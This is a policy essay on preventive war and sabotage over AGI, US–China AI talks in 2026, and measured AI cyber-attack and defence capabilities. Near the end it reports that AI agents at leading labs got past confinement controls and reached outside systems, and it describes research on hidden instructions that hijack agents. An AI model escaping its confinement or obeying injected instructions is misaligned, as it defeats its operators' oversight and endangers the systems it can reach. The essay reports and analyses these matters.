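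How much a country would lose also depends on the kind of power that AI gives its rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which its adversaries' nuclear weapons no longer deter it. A country would lose influence if a rival gained subnuclear dominance, and could be destroyed if the rival gained a strategic monopoly. A government that expects its rival to gain only subnuclear dominance therefore has much less reason to risk a nuclear war.

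Leaders must also believe that force would work. If AGI development depends on a few enormous data centres, an attacker has few targets to hit. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND counts hundreds of AI-related targets in both the United States and China, and says that neither country could hit all those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is easy, partly because they have a smaller task in mind. A saboteur might need to disable only the sites where one frontier project trains its models to interrupt that project, but an attacker trying to keep a whole country from AGI would also have to deal with every other site that could take over the work.

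The third variable, cost, includes the force used, the retaliation and the war that might follow. Resilient infrastructure raises the cost because an attacker has to strike more targets with more force, and the attack is less likely to stay small or deniable.

The fourth variable is the expectation of conflict, which for Burdette and Demelash includes excessive demands by a stronger rival as well as armed attack. The United States would probably not bomb British data centres, however close Britain came to AGI, because few Americans expect Britain to threaten them. Leaders who already believe that war with a rival is coming have more reason to prefer fighting before the rival has AGI.

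In the most dangerous case that RAND's Burdette and Demelash describe, leaders must believe all at once that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and permanently, that the shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force can prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. The last belief is the hardest to hold when the rival has nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms.

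### The leader's last chance

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that preventive war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. Most of the debate about MAIM concerns a state that is behind and strikes the leader. If the RAND analysis is right, the more likely attacker is the leader, after it has built AGI.

This fits Fearon's model, in which a rising state keeps the peace because it will be stronger later. A state that already has AGI, with a rival a few months behind, is at the height of its relative power and expects to decline as soon as the rival catches up, so it lacks that reason to wait. It also knows that AGI is possible, has some idea of what the technology does, and may be able to use its own AI to make an attack easier. A lagging state trying to prevent a monopoly on AGI would have to act on weaker evidence, against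 a rival that may already be stronger.

The monopolist's window of opportunity lasts as long as its lead. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. A monopoly that lasted a few months would leave little time to turn it into military strength, which makes an attack less attractive, but also little time for deliberation.

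The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It was hostile to the Soviet Union and expected it to build a bomb eventually, but did not attack. American leaders did not expect a Soviet bomb as early as 1949, so they may not have noticed that their last chance was passing. One case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the low probability that Burdette and Demelash assign to preventive war in general.

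### What leaders believe

Every variable in this framework concerns what leaders expect. A government can start a war over a superintelligence that was never going to work, or ignore one that is a month away. For that reason, Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the world raises the odds of an attack, but failing to convince them leaves them unprepared for the technology. He says most people would call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he doesn't think this settles the matter.

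A practical reason to inform leaders early is that those who know little about AI now may learn about it later anyway. If they first take it seriously during a crisis, they'll have to learn what AGI is, how good their intelligence reports are and what a strike would achieve, all in the same few weeks.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to the first state to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those procedures normally give sceptical officials a chance to question the intelligence.

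Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that powerful states have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that espionage and preparation for sabotage are routine work, that many American analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and that Chinese analysts are presumably just as alert. Their reply is persuasive about preparation, but a head of government who must approve an attack on a nuclear power may have given AI much less thought than the analysts who plan it.

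Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change. Few people today regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but the two authors note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that as officials grasp what is at stake, sabotage will become easier to justify, both at home and abroad. If that happens, the gap between the analyst and the head of government will shrink, weakening one of the main restraints on an early attack.

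### No test explosion

A nuclear programme ends in a weapon that its owner can test, and other countries can detect the explosion. Delaney points out that superintelligence has no comparable threshold. Crossing some agreed line a week before China would not by itself make the United States supreme. Supremacy would depend on the gap between the two countries' capabilities, and China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's.

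China would therefore have to measure a gap, which is harder than detecting an event. It can test its own systems but may see only what its rival chooses to release. Superintelligence Strategy adds that a state could use AI to generate elaborate deceptions, a "fog of war machine" that hides its actions and intentions.

The gap can also grow in steps too small to provoke anyone. Suppose a leading state is three months ahead and adds one month to its lead every quarter. After three years it is 15 months ahead, yet none of the reports its rival received was much worse than the last. If the rival tolerated a lead of 14 months, its leaders would find it hard to justify a war over 15. A leading state that understands this has good reason to avoid sudden announcements.

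A government could decide in advance how large a gap it will accept, but it would still have to measure the gap. Suppose it decides to strike once its rival is 12 months ahead, and its estimates of the gap follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. The table gives the chance of error for a single estimate.

| Estimate that triggers a strike | Strikes a rival only 6 months ahead | Misses a rival 18 months ahead |
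|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16% | 16% |
| 18 months | 2% | 50% |

With the lower trigger and a new estimate every quarter, the government has about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if its errors are independent. Real errors tend to persist, as the American belief that China's first bomb would use plutonium did. A government with a persistent error has fewer separate chances of a false alarm, but a few more months of watching won't correct the error.

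Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In an earlier essay, he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned that poor intelligence might lead states to sabotage projects prematurely. Jason Ross Arnold also objects that a sudden jump in capability could catch a poorly informed rival off guard. Waiting for proof reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm but increases the risk of being caught by such a jump.

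Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They deny that MAIM is to blame, because any race to superintelligence would have the same dangers, and they think MAIM's proposals for talks and verification would reduce them. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but it means accepting that governments would probably misjudge when to act without such measures. An openly declared policy of sabotage might also tempt more governments to act on weak evidence, depending on whether verification is in place before the threats are made.

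They think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia might know very little about how close an American company was to superintelligence, but it would know much more about its own agents and its access to the company's network, and would probably notice when these stopped working. The example suggests that a government may conclude that its window is closing long before it has good evidence that it needs to attack, because it can see its means of attack disappearing more clearly than it can see the danger growing.

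### Intelligence recursion as a red line

A red line is useful if both sides can tell when someone has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They argue that a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting such a project.

That extreme case is clear, but a company might approach it gradually. Its AI systems might first write the code, then run the experiments, then choose which experiments to run, while a shrinking staff approved their choices. At some stage the approvals would become a formality, but to recognise this, an outside observer would need to know how carefully staff were reviewing what they approved. In satellite images, a data centre running AI researchers may look much like one answering customers' questions.

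Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws also use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" alone would be too vague to shape a rival's expectations, and they want governments to keep talking about which developments would provoke them.

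The power grid is an imperfect precedent for AI. Nobody knows exactly how large a blackout would bring retaliation, but everyone would know that there had been a blackout. With an intelligence recursion, governments would be unsure both where the threshold lies and whether a recursion is happening. Vague red lines for AI would therefore need better monitoring than vague red lines for cyberattacks.

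Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, the first small acts of sabotage can serve as a warning that a rival has gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that MAIM works even if the victim never learns who attacked it. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but a company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers and is unlikely to see the failure as a warning from Beijing. An attacker that wants to warn a rival has to give up some of the deniability that made covert sabotage seem safe.

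Rehman and his colleagues also object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI programme, because it loses the programme either way. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and that losing its programme, whether by halting or through sabotage, leaves it with 10. The state should then keep racing unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should threaten only especially risky kinds of development, so that a rival can avoid sabotage by choosing a safer path. This changes the calculation considerably. If the state could give up autonomous AI research and keep an ordinary AI industry worth 40, it would do so once the chance of successful sabotage passed two thirds:

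$$100(1-p) + 10p < 40 \quad\text{when}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The example assumes that no one else wins the race in the meantime. A state that feared a rival would win would value the safer path less, so the threat would have to be more certain to deter it. The safer path must also actually be worth 40 to the state. If the red line covered most commercially useful AI, the state would be little better off than if it had no safer path.

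Abecassis similarly doubts that sabotage would cost a determined rival enough to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop the rival, because the rival must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. They add that a rival confirms its hostile intentions if it hardens its project and refuses to negotiate. But companies also need protection from ordinary criminals and spies, so protection alone is weak evidence of hostility.

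### How much warning a recursion would give

A government that treats recursion as its red line has to detect it, decide what to do and act before the project is beyond reach. If Abecassis is right that a recursion could take only days to weeks, the red line is useless. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years, which they think would leave plenty of time. They also quote Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research "in a year, or a month". A rival's chance to respond might depend on which of those is closer to the truth.

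How fast AI improves depends on whether the feedback sustains itself. AI systems that are better at research make the next improvement come sooner, but the easier ideas run out, and experiments need chips that even a brilliant researcher cannot produce quickly. Suppose the first doubling of a system's research ability takes four months, and superintelligence requires ten doublings. The table shows how long reaching superintelligence would take under different assumptions about each later doubling. The figures are invented and serve only to show the pattern.

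| Each doubling, compared with the one before | All ten doublings | The last five |
|---|---|---|
| Takes half as long | 8 months | 1 week |
| Takes four fifths as long | 18 months | 4 months |
| Takes equally long | 40 months | 20 months |
| Takes 1.2 times as long | 104 months | 74 months |

In the fastest case, the recursion lasts eight months, but half of the doublings and nearly all of the growth in ability come in the final week. Abecassis and his critics could therefore both claim to be right, and part of their disagreement may be about when to start counting.

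The first doubling takes four months in every row, so even a rival that watched it perfectly could not tell which row it was in. The second doubling takes two months in the fastest case and nearly five in the slowest. Suppose the rival waits for that evidence, which takes six weeks to reach its leaders, and that they then need three weeks to decide and two weeks to carry out the attack. In the fastest case, the second doubling ends in month six and the tenth in month eight, so the attack arrives about two weeks after the tenth. In every other row, it arrives at least eight months before the tenth doubling ends.

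A government could avoid being late by striking as soon as it learned that a recursion had begun. It would then be ready in the third month, even in the fastest case. But it would not know whether the project was five months or more than eight years from superintelligence. In the slow case, it would have attacked a nuclear power over research that was already running into difficulties.

All this makes a red line before recursion more attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, the same inspections could support an earlier line with a wider margin of safety. An earlier line gives more warning, but it also forbids more of what companies want to do, and evidence that a project is dangerous is weaker at that stage. For example, a limit on the compute used in a training run would be easy to state but would rule out many harmless systems.

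### The CNAS study and the reply from Beijing

In August 2026 a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, took up the question of when the United States should intervene against a Chinese project. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), whose lead author is the former White House official Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It divides the competition into four phases:

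- Both states are pursuing AGI.
- One state is on the cusp of it.
- One state has AGI and the other does not.
- Both states have it.

These phases match well with the two kinds of attack that Burdette and Demelash compare. When one state is on the cusp of AGI, the other has its last chance to prevent a monopoly. Once one state alone has AGI, it has a chance to preserve its monopoly, but only until the other catches up. Stokes warns, however, that the phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". A government might then still be debating which phase it was in when the next one began.

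The study also gives reasons to doubt that the cusp would be a last chance. A state with AGI would gain wealth or military power only after applying it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. It is also unclear whether China is racing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but Stokes finds that China's AI community does not pursue it as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley does, and may never do so. An American strike might therefore hit a project that China's leaders had not seen as a bid for dominance.

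Stokes wants the US government to prepare for a surprise breakthrough that puts China ahead, by examining whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack or physical force could keep China from reaching AGI first. He recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and better tracking of the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. The tracking probably matters more, because officials can learn from an exercise how they would disagree, but not what a Chinese laboratory has recently achieved.

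He also recommends that the United States be ready to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft might still be possible after it was too late for a useful strike, so American leaders who counted on it would have less reason to attack. Delaney expects much the same of a China that could steal American models.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded with a commentary that accuses CNAS of openly discussing military strikes on Chinese data centres and calls talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also reports that Stokes conceded such options could cause severe tensions and raise the danger of military escalation. It describes CNAS as close to the US government, noting that one of its founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House.

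Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states will come to accept sabotage as self-defence against a bid for dominance. The Global Times commentary treats it as an extension of American efforts to hold back Chinese technology, and warns that the global digital order will collapse if countries can label one another's supercomputers, chip plants and power grids as strategic threats. The commentary is not Chinese policy, and Stokes asks the American government only to study the use of force, alongside diplomacy and espionage. But if Chinese officials share the commentary's view, they would be unlikely to take a small act of sabotage as a measured warning about recursion.

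An exercise of this kind might also alarm China. If Chinese intelligence learned that American officials had rehearsed an intervention, China could conclude that one was more likely and prepare for it. The officials could reduce that risk by examining the reasons to hold back, including the possibility that their intelligence is wrong, as seriously as the reasons to attack.

### Making the decision less urgent

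If a government is unlikely to recognize its last chance, it would help to make missing it matter less, and better information is one way to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja favour verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They doubt that states will accept such intrusions voluntarily, but think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to. States would then move from spying on one another to an enforceable agreement.

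The transition is the difficult part, because a state that opens its data centres to inspectors also shows a possible attacker where they are and how they work. It gains safety only if the inspections convince the rival that no attack is needed. Verifying chips would also reveal more about a project's size than about what its AI systems were doing. Inspectors looking for a recursion would need some access to the research, which is what companies most want to keep secret.

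A strategy from RAND relies much less on knowing what the rival is doing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. They present Rideout as a way to avoid disaster whatever course the path to AGI takes, rather than as a plan to win the race or slow it down. The idea draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines, for instance, let a country retaliate after a first strike, so its leaders didn't have to launch their missiles at the first alarm.

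Rideout proposes measures that would change two of Burdette and Demelash's variables. Resilient infrastructure makes an attack on the United States less effective, which discourages a rival from trying one. Defences against AI-enabled weapons reduce how much the United States would lose if the rival reached AGI first, which weakens the American motive to strike. If American leaders were confident that they could withstand the first months of a Chinese lead, a mistaken estimate of China's progress would be less dangerous.

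The strategy's weakness is that nobody knows what the United States would have to withstand. Engineers could design a missile silo against a known range of warheads, but they can't do the same for weapons that a superintelligence has yet to invent. Rideout should therefore help most if AI increases military power gradually, and least if the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe is possible. Resilience also takes years to build, and Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a rival could see some forms of it as a drastic escalation.

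Diplomacy has moved faster than either proposal. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese text refers to AI and the American one to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind.

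Because the White House now calls all AI "super intelligence", the US and Chinese governments have no shared term for the much more powerful systems over which they might fight, and they do not seem to have looked for one. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz).

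The dialogue has nevertheless begun. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, describes a first session in the United States in September, led by the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The governments scheduled the next session for 27 November. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the incident channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious problems.

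Such a channel would be most useful after something visible had gone wrong. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a badly designed test, Beijing could ask Washington before retaliating whether the attack was deliberate, and Washington could say what it knew. The channel would be much less useful to a government that suspected a secret recursion, because its rival would have strong reasons to deny it. Shared testing methods might eventually help, because two governments that measure AI the same way can at least argue about the same numbers.

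After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a more specific result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders want a human involved before any major military operation. This addresses the danger that an automated system starts a war by itself, but it would not restrain a president who was convinced that the time had come to strike.

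Three days before Trump and Xi met, the American Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports warm words and promises of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough. It also reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures over the new restrictions. In Burdette and Demelash's terms, regular talks may persuade Chinese leaders that conflict is avoidable, while the restrictions give them reason to expect a larger and longer American lead. The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The agenda Bessent described in November covered testing, incidents and human control of AI. He did not mention inspections or autonomous AI research.

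## Measurements of AI in cyber defence: does the rival become harder to sabotage

Talks between governments take months, and AI companies keep improving their models in the meantime. That could close a rival's window of opportunity without anyone meaning to. Suppose China is relying on cyberattacks to disrupt an American AI project if the project becomes too dangerous. The American company uses each new model to find and repair weaknesses in its own software, and each model does this better than the last. By the time China's leaders decide to act, their hackers can no longer get in. China has then lost the means of stopping the project that was least expensive and least likely to start a war.

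*Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that a frontier project might have so many AI systems fixing bugs, largely by themselves, that it could withstand even a leading state's highest-priority operations. The paper treats this as uncertain because nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. It adds that the answer matters most between great powers, whose resources are similar enough that neither can outspend the other.

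### What the claim requires

AI can shut out a state's hackers only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A model that finds flaws helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects better models to strengthen defences and also to enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale. Defenders can read their own source code and search for flaws before they put a system into use, but attackers can choose when to strike and need only one way in.

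Suppose a state's hackers have ten separate ways into a company's network, and the company's AI has an 80% chance of finding and closing each one. The hackers then have an 89% chance of keeping at least one. To bring that below 10%, the AI would need about a 99% chance of finding and closing each one. Layered defences help a great deal. If each way in depends on two flaws, and the company has an 80% chance of repairing each flaw, the hackers' chance falls to about a third. These figures assume that the company's successes and failures are independent, which overstates the hackers' chances, because a model good enough to find one flaw will often find others like it.

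Finding a flaw protects no one until a repair, or patch, is installed. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In November 2026 Google reported that at least one group of attackers no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Anyone who installs the patch late is then worse off than before its release.

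The attacker's AI also improves, so the leader has to stay far enough ahead for its lead to matter. If both sides improve together, the attacker may find new ways in as fast as it loses old ones.

### Attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has the longest public series of measurements. It gives models self-contained hacking exercises and measures the length of each exercise by the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed real experts on over a third of the exercises and relies on estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of exercise that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

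In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one. Two models released after February, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

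The estimate does not depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The exercises are a bigger problem, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore can't say how much further the newest models could go, or whether they mark a new, faster trend.

Short exercises also leave out much of what a saboteur has to do, such as keeping track of an attack while moving from one machine to the next. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten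 attempts and AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. In both ranges, the model started with access to a small network that nobody was defending.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. This was OpenAI's judgement of its own product, but AISI published some independent support for it three months later.

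AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with an American security company. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong access controls and automatic protection on its machines. Its designers did not deliberately leave a way through. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the research systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be for the fastest run.

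AISI spent five months preparing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. At $168 a run, a state could make about 6,000 attempts for a million dollars. With enough computing power, it could make them all at once, which would be hard to do with human specialists because they are scarce.

The test is still weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended AI company. Zero Energy had no security staff and no AI watching for intruders, so a model did not need to avoid detection. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned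 that the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them.

The machines on the range also had none of the patches issued since the end of August 2026. Microsoft alone released about 3,500 security fixes in the following three months. Nobody has published a run against a fully updated version of the same network, so it is unclear how much quick patching would have helped.

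### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

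Anthropic also searched for flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use and volunteers often maintain. By the same date it had told the volunteers about 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. Repairs took two weeks on average, but that figure presumably leaves out the flaws not yet repaired, which were the great majority. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

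Anthropic publishes running totals for flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
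| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic was reporting about 150 flaws a week, and the projects were repairing about 23. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. Anthropic's models had also flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and people had checked only about 6,400 of them.

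Some of the flaws in the backlog may not be real. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but Anthropic sent more than 3,000 others straight to the projects without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and that six were real but minor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes his experience and a critical review by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity could find only 217 repairs in Anthropic's detailed public ledger.

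Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repairs and its ledger 202. He also compared severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the people who maintain the software, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Garrity still thinks AI is very useful for finding flaws. The disagreement is mostly about how many of them matter and whether anyone is repairing them.

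Companies that repair their own code do much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these firms being able to change their own software without waiting for a volunteer.

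Large suppliers have also sped up their patching. Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches. But customers still have to test and install each patch, and faulty patches do damage. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April update that could make some Windows servers restart endlessly. For an AI company in the middle of a training run, a bad patch on the wrong machines could have much the same effect as minor sabotage. The maker of Ubuntu Linux has started offering some customers AI-written patches before its engineers finish checking them, which saves time but adds to that risk.

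A frontier AI company resembles Mozilla more than a volunteer project, because it has money, engineers, the best models and control over the code it writes. However, Anthropic says that much of its own infrastructure rests on the kind of open-source software it has been searching for flaws. An AI company doesn't have to wait for volunteers to fix a flaw in that software, because it can write its own patch and install it privately. It could also keep the flaw secret, and its government might then use it against a rival who is still exposed. This would strengthen both the leader's defence and its attack, but it would leave everyone else who uses the software in danger.

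None of these counts measures whether any way in remains, which is what a saboteur would most like to know. Hackaday reports that only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 had been added to the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Most repairs therefore fix flaws that nobody is known to have used. But a state saving a flaw for a crisis would try to keep it off such a list. In one recent case, a group with suspected links to China used an unknown flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a patch appeared.

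### Does the leader gain faster?

A lead of a given length matters more when progress is faster. If the length of the exercises that models can complete doubles every eight months, a rival six months behind has models that can complete exercises about 60% as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the figure is about 40%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A company that had searched that network with GPT-6 Astra, for a few hundred dollars a run, could have found the attack routes and closed them before a rival with an older model found any.

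This is the best evidence that AI could keep a lagging state out of its rival's systems, but it is indirect. AISI measured whether models could break in, not whether a better model could find and fix every route before a weaker one attacked. The weaker model would also have help from human attackers, and the lagging state's hackers may already have access.

Some signs suggest that attackers can use a given software flaw for less time than they once could. The estimates that Axelrod and Iliev relied on in 2014 suggested that other people rarely rediscovered a given flaw. In 2026 the developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to control computers remotely, said they had seen several cases in which an AI tool found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws that software projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. These are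 scattered examples, and nobody seems to have measured the overall rate of rediscovery.

If ways into the leader's systems close sooner but AI makes new ones easy to find, an attacker's position may hardly change. Suppose a way in has a 50% chance of lasting the year, and a state that loses it has an 80% chance of finding another. The state then has a 90% chance of still being able to attack next year, so it has little more reason to hurry than before. The leader's hardening puts pressure on a rival to act early only once it also slows the search for new ways in.

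That search depends partly on who can use the models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its partners, and OpenAI at first gave Astra's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. Neither restriction is likely to hold a major rival back for long. Anthropic expects many companies to have models of similar ability soon. A state might also steal the model, and its hackers could then search the company's network with the same AI the company uses to defend it.

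### Securing a laboratory against a state

In 2024, RAND proposed a five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. Level 3 should keep out organised criminals, level 4 the routine operations of leading states, and level 5 their top-priority operations. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies are generally believed to be at level 2 or 3. It describes reaching level 4 or 5 as a substantial challenge, which a company would be very unlikely to meet with quick fixes over a few months.

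AI has probably shortened part of this work since then, because models now do much of the searching for software flaws that used to take rare specialists. But a leading state can also recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or break into a contractor. To guard against these, a company has to vet staff, choose trustworthy suppliers and often rebuild its network so that fewer people and machines can reach the most important systems. Better bug-finding does little to speed up those jobs, which involve construction, contracts and arguments with researchers who want easy access to their work.

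OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some idea of how much stronger security can disrupt work. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that the company paused certain training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI encrypted checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that its new safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, and slow or stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

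Two weeks is a small loss if it keeps a superpower out, but these measures were mainly intended to stop the model and its users from doing harm. There was good reason for them, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents at leading laboratories got past controls meant to confine them and reached outside systems. A company that has trouble containing its own software is unlikely to be ready for a foreign intelligence service. These failures may have improved later defences by showing the companies which controls did not work.

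Using AI for defence also creates new weaknesses. Agents that repair a company's software need permission to read and change it, so an attacker who can mislead or take over such an agent gains the same access. Help Net Security's November review describes research on hidden instructions that hijack an agent when it reads them. The researchers retrained agents on more examples of these attacks, and in three of four tests the agents became easier to hijack. The review also reports that someone slipped a password-stealing program into Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents. Companies have to trust such tools more as they hand over more of their security to AI.

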